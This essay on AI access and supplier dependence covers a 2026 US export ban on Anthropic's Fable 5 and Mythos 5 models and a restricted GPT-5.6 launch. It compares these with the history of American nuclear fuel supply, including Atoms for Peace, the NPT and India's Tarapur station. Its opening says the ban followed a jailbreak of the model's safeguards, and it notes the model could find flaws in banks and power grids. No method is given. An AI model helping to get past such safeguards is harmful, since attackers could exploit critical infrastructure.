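David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak and that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said Amodei refused, so the administration reluctantly issued the order. In Axios's report on the ban, another official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, perhaps within a few weeks.

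The general argument for acting fast is good. If a model can find unknown flaws in banks and power grids, and its safeguards have failed, attackers could do serious damage while officials consult the public or wait for a judge. A guarantee that forbade every sudden cut-off would prevent the supplier from responding to a real emergency.

It is much less clear that June 2026 was such an emergency. Anthropic found that several older models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws in Amazon's report. It also found that every model it tested, even its small model Haiku 4.5, could write the code that exploited one of the flaws. If that is right, the order denied British hospitals a capability that anyone in China already had. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position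 in an open letter.

The government may have known more than it published. The news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised the suspicion with the company.

Some critics suspected that the order stemmed instead from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the two sides were already in court. Sacks denied any connection. Even the possibility is worrying for foreign users, because they could lose access over a dispute between an American company and its own government.

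Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some members of Congress didn't know the standard either. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what evidence he had used, what would persuade him to lift the order, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

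*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes a broader criticism. It accepts that there are sensible reasons to give some users access before others, but asks who chooses those users, by what published criteria, and how excluded users can appeal. It directs these questions at the AI companies as well as at Washington. It also contrasts the American executive order of 2 June, which relies on a classified threshold, with the EU's AI Act, which lets officials demand access to a model only under powers set out in published law.

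The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes public criteria, written findings, a right of appeal, and emergency orders that expire after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. These changes would make withdrawal follow clearer rules, but the 30-day limit would not have shortened the June shutdown, which lasted 19 days. The proposals also mainly concern American developers and Congress, so a Brazilian ministry, for example, would still need its own right to object.

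### How allied governments reacted

Britain spent the weekend after the order asking for an exemption, and the EU lobbied too. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* quoted an unnamed source who said there was "zero chance" of Britain getting one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban as AI ‘kill switch’ fears grow* reported that officials thought any relaxation would more likely apply to everyone.

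The order came just before the G7 summit in France. President Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", and a European Commission spokesman said that a solution should not discriminate against partners, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said more mildly that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be wrong not to build and diversify in response. G7 leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* reported that Washington had not committed to one.

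Several European politicians described the order as the use of a kill switch. *The Anthropic episode*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disagrees. It argues that officials probably restricted foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available, and that Americans lost the models too. Judging by the public record, this seems right about the motive. It would not reassure a European hospital much, since the hospital would lose the model whatever Washington intended.

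Dean Ball, an American policy analyst who briefly served in the Trump administration, said the overall policy looked strange because the same administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while denying Britain the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

### Restoration, and a limited release for GPT-5.6

The administration reopened access to Americans first. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

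In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on how it handles Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to do so or if circumstances changed. Foreign customers therefore got their service back without a promise that it would continue. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to help test them.

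ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited much longer. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

A government can limit access without issuing an order, as the US government did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict the new model to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to limit a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June by releasing a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* reports that OpenAI's chief executive,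 Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access customer by customer.

OpenAI said this should not become normal practice and scheduled the public release for 9 July. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on that release, a White House official insisted that companies need no permission and decide for themselves when to launch.

Nobody outside the preview lost a model they had been using, so a guarantee against withdrawal alone would not have applied. The recipient would have needed a promised start date for access. Officials did not have to test whether the law allowed them to block foreign users, because OpenAI agreed to their request.

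### Revocation without coercion

The June order proves that the United States can cut its closest allies off from a frontier model overnight, but not that it has used access to coerce them. Coercion requires a demand, such as "change your tax on our companies or lose the model". Press accounts of the dispute describe demands on Anthropic but none on a foreign government. When Britain requested an exemption, Washington had an obvious chance to ask for something in return, but it reportedly just refused. Washington may have made a demand privately, but there is no public evidence of one.

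The pressure on Anthropic looks much more like coercion. According to Sacks, officials told the company to fix or withdraw the model and imposed controls when it refused. They lifted the controls after it accepted their conditions. Foreign users lost access as a side effect. The episode may still make a later threat against a foreign government more believable, because Washington has shown that it can act within hours and will accept some damage to its own industry.

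The June 2026 cut-off is weaker evidence of how much harm losing access would do. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals and companies in Britain had been using Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, so no hospital could have come to rely on it very heavily, and older Claude models remained available as a fallback. Losing every American model after five years of use would do more harm.

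The cut-off order also hurt American customers, because Anthropic could not tell them from foreign ones. This gave the administration a reason to settle quickly. If developers learn to verify nationality, the next order could leave Americans unaffected and would be easier to keep in place.

A promise of the same access as American customers would not have helped Brazil while both models were off for everyone. After 26 June, its value would have depended on which American customers it referred to. If the American government had promised Brazil's electricity companies the same treatment as American ones, they would have had a claim to Mythos 5 once American infrastructure operators got it back. A promise of the same treatment as ordinary American customers would have restored only Fable 5, on 1 July.

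## What Atoms for Peace offered and what followed

Since the 1950s, dozens of countries have built nuclear power stations that run on foreign fuel. The American programme Atoms for Peace shaped the terms for many of them, and its history provides decades of evidence about the effects of such dependence. The programme the United States delivered was quite different from the one President Eisenhower first proposed.

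### The bank that Eisenhower proposed

Eisenhower addressed the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. By then the United States had conducted 42 nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union had also exploded several devices. In the speech, published as the Eisenhower Library's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), he admitted that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons had ended and that other countries, possibly all of them, would eventually learn how to build them. He added that even a vast superiority in weapons could not prevent terrible damage from a surprise attack. A country that expects its lead to shrink has a reason to offer access while others still want what it has.

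Eisenhower proposed that the leading nuclear governments, which had to include the Soviet Union, give uranium and *fissile material* (material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) from their stockpiles to a new agency under the United Nations. The agency would guard this "bank" against seizure and distribute the material for farming, medicine and, above all, electricity in regions short of power.

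The donors would have given up some control, because an international agency would have supplied the material and Washington could not have stopped deliveries simply by changing its mind. Eisenhower also hoped the plan would begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's stockpiles, since material given to the agency could not go into bombs. He expected the first contributions to be small and thought the plan could start without a complete system of worldwide inspection, which the two sides had been unable to discuss without suspicion.

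Eisenhower's proposals for détente with the Soviet Union came to nothing, according to Milestone Documents' *Atoms for Peace Speech*, although the United Nations unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956 and it began work the next year. The superpowers did not hand over their stockpiles. In an article for the Arms Control Association, Rauf (2015) writes that the first concrete steps towards an international fuel reserve came only in 2010.

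### Agreements between pairs of governments

In practice, the United States mostly made separate agreements with individual countries. It offered research reactors, fuel and training, and in return the recipient promised to use them peacefully and accepted inspections. A research reactor is a small reactor that produces neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes, and it usually generates no electricity. In an early conference statement held in ICAAD's online collection, the United States said it had agreements with 39 nations.

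The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argues that suppliers used this help much as they use foreign aid, to strengthen alliances, limit their adversaries' influence and secure oil. One of his cases is American assistance to Iran from 1957 to 1979, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of his book *Atomic Assistance*. When the help ended after the revolution, Iran kept the American research reactor in Tehran and the people who knew how to run it.

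American officials also expected the programme to give them influence. Miller quotes a 1957 National Security Council report in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that predicted American leadership in civil nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept inspection. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the ways to keep influence over foreign programmes.

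Sweden came to depend on American nuclear supplies without anyone having to threaten it. It began its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. Its reactors used American heavy water, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium, and military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with the United States. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that reactors using ordinary water and enriched uranium made more financial sense, which meant buying American fuel and accepting American inspection. The United States had kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage this choice. Sweden later gave up on building a bomb, and Miller considers its dependence on American supplies a significant reason, though not the only one.

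### Access in exchange for limits

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these separate deals into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection of their nuclear material. Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament talks. The IAEA both promotes nuclear technology and polices its use. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines this combination as a possible model for governing AI.

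Article IV is a vague guarantee of access. The treaty commits its members to help one another with equipment, materials and information, but it names no supplier, quantity, price or delivery date, so a supplier can still refuse to sell fuel to a country that has fully complied with the treaty.

Suppliers can also change their terms. In 1978 the United States began requiring its customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. The change affected India's American-fuelled power station at Tarapur. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, adopted the same condition in 1992.

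The treaty also leaves recipients some discretion, because it does not forbid them to enrich uranium. A government can build an enrichment plant, say that it wants secure fuel for its power stations, and end up able to make bomb material. Iran has defended its enrichment as a way to secure fuel. A country that distrusts its supplier therefore has an honest reason to build an enrichment plant, even though that is the kind of plant that worries the supplier most.

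### Did civil nuclear help spread weapons?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, thinks peaceful nuclear assistance contributed to the spread of weapons. He assembled more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. He found the risk even in help that looks innocent, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor. Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) describe a similar finding by Brown and Kaplow, that the IAEA's technical cooperation makes the spread of weapons more likely.

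Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, studied only *sensitive assistance*, the kind that brings a country close to a bomb. He included help designing weapons, transfers of large amounts of weapons-grade material, and help building plants for enrichment or for *reprocessing*, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Twelve countries first received such help between 1958 and 1997. Kroenig estimated how this help changed a country's chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in a given year, using data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000 and allowing for differences in wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances.

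Kroenig estimated that sensitive assistance raised a country's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338%. But only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons during the period, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. The result held when Kroenig removed each of the three in turn, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The standard error for the 711% estimate implies that assistance multiplied the risk by anywhere from about 2 to about 28.

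Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann, whether countries that build nuclear power stations go on to seek bombs, and found that most do not. He lists 28 countries that had a power reactor running or under construction at some time between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. Of the 17 countries that have pursued them since 1954, only five had begun a nuclear energy programme beforehand, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

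He then compared the chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year between 1954 and 2000. It was 0.17% for countries with a working power reactor and 0.25% for those without. When he also counted reactors under construction, the chance was higher for countries with an energy programme (0.51%) than for those without (0.20%). These percentages come from very few events. The 0.17% is one weapons programme in 592 country-years (one country observed for one year), and the 0.51% is four in 780.

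Miller also ran nine statistical models, with different measures and controls, to test whether having an energy programme made states more likely to seek weapons. None showed a clear effect, and in seven the estimate was slightly negative. With so few cases, though, a moderate effect could easily go undetected. In one model that controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by an estimated 40%. That is much smaller than the sevenfold effect of industrial capacity, but it would still matter if it were real.

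### Why the studies disagree

The three studies count different things as nuclear help.

| What a country received | Fuhrmann | Kroenig | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signed civil agreement, but no reactor | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A research reactor | Counts | Does not count | Does not count |
| A power reactor | Counts | Does not count | Counts |
| A reprocessing plant | Counts if a civil agreement covers it | Counts | Does not count without a power reactor |

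More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a power reactor. Miller groups them with the countries that have no energy programme. India made its 1974 nuclear explosive with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. That supports Fuhrmann's warning about innocent-looking help, but Kroenig's definition of sensitive assistance excludes research reactors, so India appears in his data as a country that got the bomb without such assistance.

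How a single country is coded can also change a result. Miller treats North Korea as having no energy programme, although it had a power reactor under construction for about a year in the early 2000s, under a deal to freeze its plutonium programme. On that coding, 44% of the weapons-seekers with energy programmes succeeded, and 37.5% of those without. Had he coded North Korea the other way, the figures would have been 50% and about 29%. Kroenig discusses Egypt as a country that repeatedly failed to find a nuclear supplier, but in his data he also lists it as a recipient of French reprocessing help in 1980.

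A harder problem is that suppliers choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) finds that they favour allies, enemies of their enemies, and democracies. An ally with a dangerous neighbour is likely both to receive nuclear help and to want a bomb, so the two can be correlated even if the help does not cause the desire for a bomb. A government that already wants a bomb may also sign civil agreements to learn skills it could use to build one.

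Kroenig tried to address this by comparing recipients with similar countries that received no sensitive help, which raised the estimated effect to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on measurable traits such as income and rivalries, not on a secret decision to build a bomb. Selection could bias Miller's result in the other direction if suppliers had refused reactors to the most dangerous customers. Miller found two countries where outsiders tried to prevent power reactors, Libya and Iran, succeeding only in Libya.

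Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, replied directly to Fuhrmann, but the findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are the most dangerous to share, because they provide bomb material and end the recipient's dependence on suppliers. Training and small reactors leave skills that no supplier can take back, and the recipient loses much less if the help stops than a country with large power stations would. Miller offers roughly this explanation for why technical aid might raise the risk of proliferation when energy programmes don't.

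### When dependence restrained recipients, and when it failed

A nuclear energy programme makes a weapons programme harder to hide. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons. American agencies underestimated the weapons programme in about 15% of assessments when the country also had an energy programme and in about 52% when it did not, though they were also more likely to exaggerate the weapons programme when there was an energy programme. The United States imposed sanctions on weapons-seekers in 29% of country-years when they had energy programmes, compared with 9% when they did not.

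Those sanctions could cut off a country's reactor fuel. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off nuclear supplies to South Korea, and Canada threatened to block the country's purchase of power reactors unless Seoul gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Taiwan and South Korea both ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

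Taiwan and South Korea also relied on the United States for protection and aid, which Washington threatened to withdraw as well, so it is hard to say how much the fuel mattered on its own. Miller admits that friendly countries are easy cases for his argument. Alexander Lanoszka, whose book on alliances van Hooft (2020) reviewed, thinks American coercion did less than people assume, but that an ally's economic or technological reliance helped to halt weapons programmes.

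The pressure failed elsewhere. France built its bomb without facing American sanctions. South Africa faced sanctions, but its leaders thought those over apartheid would remain even if they gave up the bomb, so they had little reason to comply. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s, then waived them when it had other priorities. A supplier can use a recipient's dependence as leverage only if it is willing to accept the harm a cut-off does to its other interests and the recipient believes that complying will end the cut-off.

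Some of the effect may be invisible, because a government that expects to lose its fuel may never start a weapons programme, leaving no threat for historians to find. Reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book credit him with accounting for this.

The studies support different advice for suppliers. Kroenig's results favour selling reactors and fuel while keeping the enrichment technology, which leaves customers dependent. Fuhrmann's suggest that even this may be risky, because customers learn from what they buy. Miller wants the United States to sell more reactors because sales bring leverage, which it was losing by 2017. American companies had won contracts for only 4 of the 60 reactors then under construction worldwide, and a country that dislikes American conditions can buy from Russia.

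The three studies measured whether recipients sought or built bombs, not whether access made them less afraid of their supplier. A country can give up a bomb because it feels safe or because it fears losing its electricity, and Taiwan's officials gave the second reason. Many governments were glad that Taiwan stopped, but a supplier with that much power over a country's electricity could have asked for something less admirable.

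### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. The comparison is strongest on the politics of supply. In both cases, a leader with a temporary advantage could offer useful technology to countries that accept limits on its dangerous uses, and those countries would have to trust a supplier that could later cut them off. In her summary of a co-written study of Atoms for Peace, Sophia Hatz describes the original bargain in similar terms. She and her co-author doubt that it would transfer easily to AI, partly because intense competition makes it hard for a leading country or company to promise credibly to put safety first.

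Nuclear fuel is also easier to stockpile than AI. Low-enriched uranium does not deteriorate, and Rauf notes that it can be stored safely in steel cylinders for many years. A country can buy extra fuel while relations are good and use it after a cut-off. Fuel bought in 2026 would produce as much electricity in 2032 as new fuel would. Brazil could not stockpile hosted access to AI, and a stored copy of the weights would fall behind newer models.

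The line between civil and military use is also clearer for uranium than for AI. Inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is, and negotiators can write the percentage into an agreement. The line is imperfect, because ordinary power reactors also produce plutonium. But AI has no obvious "weapons-grade" level, as Hatz points out. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software is equally useful to the bank and to a thief, so a supplier can't provide the defensive capability without the offensive one.

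Hatz and her co-author suggest basing restrictions on capability. Under what they call *if-then commitments*, developers could continue their work unless tests revealed a dangerous ability that everyone had agreed on in advance. An access agreement could use such thresholds to decide which models need stricter terms. But the recipient would have to know the thresholds, and the American threshold for cyber capabilities is classified.

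Inspection is harder still. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements to try to detect quickly whether about 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, has gone missing. This kind of accounting would not detect someone copying a model's weights, because the original stays in place. Inspectors could count chips, but they could not learn from the count what the chips were running. Hatz considers it very difficult at present to verify that an advanced AI system is safe.

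But nuclear inspection was immature in 1953 too, and Eisenhower saw no need to wait for it to improve. Inspection later failed badly in Iraq, which acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981, and was probably only a few years from a crude bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. An AI bargain is still possible with weak verification, but the supplier has reason to begin with models whose misuse it could tolerate.

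The suppliers also differ. Eisenhower could offer uranium because his government owned it, and American law did not allow private companies to own enriched uranium until 1964. Private companies own the frontier models, and a company can fail. The American reactor builder Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in 2017, and a state that depended on one AI developer would run a similar risk even if no government wanted to cut it off.

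*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the fullest published case against the comparison. It argues that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and that AI has no scarce input comparable to plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them, Chinese firms may learn to make better ones, and more efficient algorithms reduce the number needed. The paper favors building on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

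The argument about scarcity is persuasive against plans to stop AI from spreading, because suppliers cannot run a cartel in ordinary AI while Chinese developers give away models that are perhaps a generation behind the best. The argument is weaker against a bargain over access to the newest models and the machines that run them, because the United States has most of the world's compute. The nuclear suppliers' control was also less complete than the argument implies. Miller cites research by Scott Kemp showing that a country with fairly modest technical skill could build centrifuges in secret. Most countries still bought their fuel because it was easier. When Miller wrote, 12 countries made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and 31 had working nuclear power programmes.

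AI Frontiers also objects that even one old atomic bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system depends on how good it is. It accepts that a future superintelligence might be an exception. Otherwise, a country that loses the newest model and falls back on last year's is worse off only by the difference in quality between them. A supplier would therefore gain little by threatening a cut-off unless the recipient needed the newest model, as the defenders of a power grid might.

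## What happened to American nuclear fuel guarantees after 1974

In the early 1970s, the United States was the only country that enriched uranium for foreign customers on a large scale. It promised them fuel for the economic life of their reactors, on the same terms as American utilities. In 1974 it committed the last of its enrichment capacity, and the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then investigated who had received it. A few years later, a new American law ended fuel deliveries to an Indian power station more than ten years before the agreement covering them expired.

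### The last contracts of 1974

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, owned three enrichment plants that the government had built for defence. In May 1973 it began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery, for a term of at least ten years. Customers who wanted their first delivery between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

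The AEC thought its plants could fuel reactors with a combined capacity of about 320,000 megawatts if it ran them differently and fed them more natural uranium. By the deadline it had signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000. The total of 364,000 was about 44,000 more than it thought it could fuel, equivalent to about 44 large reactors.

On 9 June the AEC stopped signing long-term contracts while it decided what to do, but made an exception for contracts President Nixon promised. During a Middle East tour, Nixon told Egypt on 14 June that it would have a contract by the end of the month. The AEC signed with Egypt and Israel on 26 June and with Iran on 30 June, while 93 other requests waited. These contracts were provisional because American law required a wider cooperation agreement with each country first. Neither Egypt nor Israel ever built the reactor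 its fuel was meant for.

The AEC then divided what remained. The figures below are based on GAO's account of the requests and how officials changed the queue.

| Customers | Requests | Standard contracts in strict order of arrival | Standard contracts after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| American utilities | 15 | 14 | 15 |
| Japan | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Western Europe | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Other foreign customers | 18 | 6 | 8 |

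American utilities got everything they had asked for, while 45 of the 78 foreign requests got only a conditional contract. Most of the difference came from the order of the queue rather than favouritism. The AEC moved one contract from Japan to Puerto Rico's utility, which counted as American, but foreign customers as a group still ended up with one more contract than strict queue order would have given them. Japan lost the most because the State Department wanted a better result for Western Europe.

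The agreements with foreign governments promised "equitable access", and American officials had told those governments that this meant first come, first served. Senior officials from five agencies recommended keeping that rule, but the AEC changed it after more talks with the State Department. The words "equitable access" did not clearly forbid the change. If Brazil accepted the same words in an agreement on AI, it would have little basis for complaint if Washington reordered the queue when capacity ran short.

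The conditional contracts depended on whether utilities could recycle plutonium from used fuel. Recycling would let the AEC's plants support about 44,000 megawatts more, which was exactly the shortfall. Regulators had not yet decided whether it was safe. On 6 August 1974, three days before he left office, Nixon assured the 45 customers that the United States would supply them whatever the regulators decided. But no private company had firmly committed to building the next enrichment plant, and GAO considered the future supply uncertain. President Carter put off commercial reprocessing of used fuel in 1977, so the condition was never met.

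### How real the shortage was

No foreign reactor stopped in 1974 for lack of American fuel. The AEC had run out of capacity for deliveries that were mostly years away, and many of the reactors on its list never opened.

Montange (1986), a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, argues in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* that the AEC's rules created much of the demand. Utilities had to commit eight years ahead or risk getting nothing. Because fuel costs little compared with a reactor, which is useless without it, they ordered enough for every reactor they might build. In 1975 the government had to let customers postpone or cancel without penalty. By 1985 the non-communist world could enrich nearly twice as much uranium as it needed, and the United States owned about three-quarters of the surplus.

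William Voigt, who ran the Energy Department's uranium business, later accepted part of this when he briefed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent agency that had taken over the AEC's licensing work in 1975. A commissioner asked him whether it had been clear, given the forecasts for nuclear power, that customers could not use the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. Voigt said yes, according to the NRC's *Proposed Briefing by DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979).

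The shortage of AI computing capacity is more immediate, since developers have already had to limit what existing customers can use. But a supplier that announced a deadline for guaranteed capacity could expect similar over-ordering, and might then refuse customers who needed it.

### Eurodif, Urenco and the customers who left

Two European enrichment companies developed in this period. West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands founded and owned Urenco, under a treaty signed in 1970. France led Eurodif, with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran as partners. Montange writes that the American cut-off prompted foreign governments to build their own plants.

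GAO's evidence limits that claim. In March 1974, three months before the suspension, the AEC's Brussels office reported that European utilities had little interest in American contracts, partly because plans for Eurodif and Urenco were becoming firmer. As late as 30 May, the office expected European requests for only seven reactors. The 33 requests then arrived within a month, apparently because Urenco's schedule had slipped and the oil crisis had led France and others to plan more reactors than Eurodif could fuel. So the Europeans had decided to build their own plants before the suspension, and for a few weeks they turned back to the United States because of doubts about those plants.

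The suspension may still have made foreign customers more determined to look elsewhere for fuel. The *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, which the White House ordered later in 1974 and the Office of the Historian published, warned that the "contracting gap" was pushing customers away. They had presidential assurances but would have preferred contracts. The report also described what the United States stood to lose. Customers' need for regular refuelling helped to enforce their promises not to build weapons, and in an emergency the government could divert enriched uranium from civilian customers to military use, which would have overridden any guarantee.

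Customers began leaving in larger numbers after Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978, which tightened the conditions for exporting nuclear fuel. In February 1979 the German utility Badenwerk ended an American contract worth about $75 million, citing "security of supply". According to a letter attached to Shea (1979), *Staff Meetings with Euratom and DOE Representatives*, its representatives praised the fuel, the price and the contract but worried that any one of several American agencies could hold up the export licence.

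By July 1979 the Department of Energy had lost seven foreign contracts, six German and one Spanish, worth about $1 billion. A letter from the Department of Energy (1979) attributes four lost contracts to reactor projects that the customers had cancelled or delayed. Germany also had a reason to favour Urenco, which it partly owned, and Voigt admitted that the German government had pressed utilities to buy from the company. European officials told the Americans that customers had cancelled mainly to use spare European capacity.

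Still, the utilities that switched were paying more. Voigt put the American price at $88.65 per unit of enrichment work and said competitors charged $20 to $30 more. Utilities that paid perhaps a quarter more for the same product must have valued something else about the supplier, and the Germans said it was reliability. By about 1984 the department had lost 20 contracts worth more than $5 billion, according to testimony that Montange quotes. The Europeans were also competing on price by then, so the later losses are weaker evidence of lost trust.

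### Tarapur and the cost of exclusivity

India had made a more specific bargain in 1963. The United States was to supply the Tarapur power station with low-enriched uranium for 30 years. In return, India agreed to use only American enriched uranium at the station until 1993 and to accept inspections of the fuel. The IAEA took over the inspections in 1971.

India tested a nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium had not come from Tarapur, where the American fuel remained under inspection, but American politicians and campaigners now opposed sending more.

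The delays started before the law changed. *Environmentalists Attack NRC's Nuclear Fuel Export Licensing* (Environmental Law Reporter, 2011) describes how three American groups, including the Sierra Club, challenged two export licences at the newly created NRC after India's agent applied for them in late 1975. American experts helped agree a delivery schedule in September 1976, but a shipment of 7.6 tonnes due a year later had still not arrived by March 1978. By then, President Carter had visited India and told its parliament that the fuel would come.

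The Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, explained the problem to the lower house of parliament that month, in a debate published as Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put Off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978). The delay had forced Tarapur to reduce its output. India was still bound by its promise not to buy fuel elsewhere, because the United States had not refused to supply it. If Washington did refuse, Desai said, India would be free to try other sources and even to reprocess its used fuel. When one member asked why India did not treat the agreement as broken, Desai answered that the fuel was only late and that the United States was entitled to follow its own procedures.

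For India, a delay was in one respect worse than a refusal, because a refusal would have released it from the exclusivity clause. A recipient of AI access could protect itself by refusing exclusivity, or by having the agreement treat a delay of, say, 60 days as a refusal. India had neither protection. Desai told parliament that he could get plenty of fuel at once by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that he would rather close Tarapur.

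### The 1978 Act and President Carter's override

India refused to accept the 1978 Act's requirement for *full-scope safeguards*, which meant inspections of all of a customer's peaceful nuclear facilities. The requirement applied to licence applications filed from 10 September 1979, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave after 10 March 1980.

The Act also divided the decision among the NRC, the president and Congress. The NRC had to find that an export met the legal criteria. If it could not, the president could authorise the export by finding that a refusal would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims. Congress then had 60 days to block the export, which required both chambers to agree. Carter first used the presidential power in April 1978, when he authorised the late shipment in *Executive Order 12055*.

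The harder case came in 1980, over two applications that India's agent had filed before the September deadline. The State Department recommended approval, and its official Nosenzo wrote in *Export License Application Analysis* that India had kept to its agreement with the United States. The administration argued that the new condition did not apply, because India had applied in time and had reasonably planned to receive the first fuel before March 1980. A critical paper in the NRC files objected that this looked like a change of position. Joseph Nye of the State Department had told Congress in 1978 that countries would have to meet the condition within two years.

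In May 1980 the NRC's commissioners voted unanimously that they could not find the criteria met (NRC, *Memorandum and Order*, 1980). Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, warned him that the vote would make congressional approval harder to get. Carter still authorised the export of almost 40 tonnes of fuel to India on 19 June (Carter, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, 1980).

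The administration mainly argued that stopping the fuel would weaken American control. Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told a House committee that India would probably then consider itself free of its own obligations, and could extract plutonium from the American fuel it had already used. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

The House voted 298 to 98 against the sale in September. The Senate supported it 48 to 46, after Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Because only a vote by both chambers could block the export, it could legally go ahead. Only one of the two shipments reached India.

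The president wanted to keep the American promise to India, but he had to overrule the regulator and came within a couple of Senate votes of losing. India received only half the fuel, and his administration had assured Congress that later shipments would have to meet the stricter law.

### Whether a later law could change the agreement

In September 1980 India applied for more fuel and asked for a formal assurance of supply. American officials replied that the agreement made assurances unnecessary, but told India informally that more fuel would be hard to get. When the two governments met in Washington on 16 and 17 April 1981, the American side said it was bound by existing law and could offer no hope of further supplies. It suggested ending the agreement amicably as one possibility.

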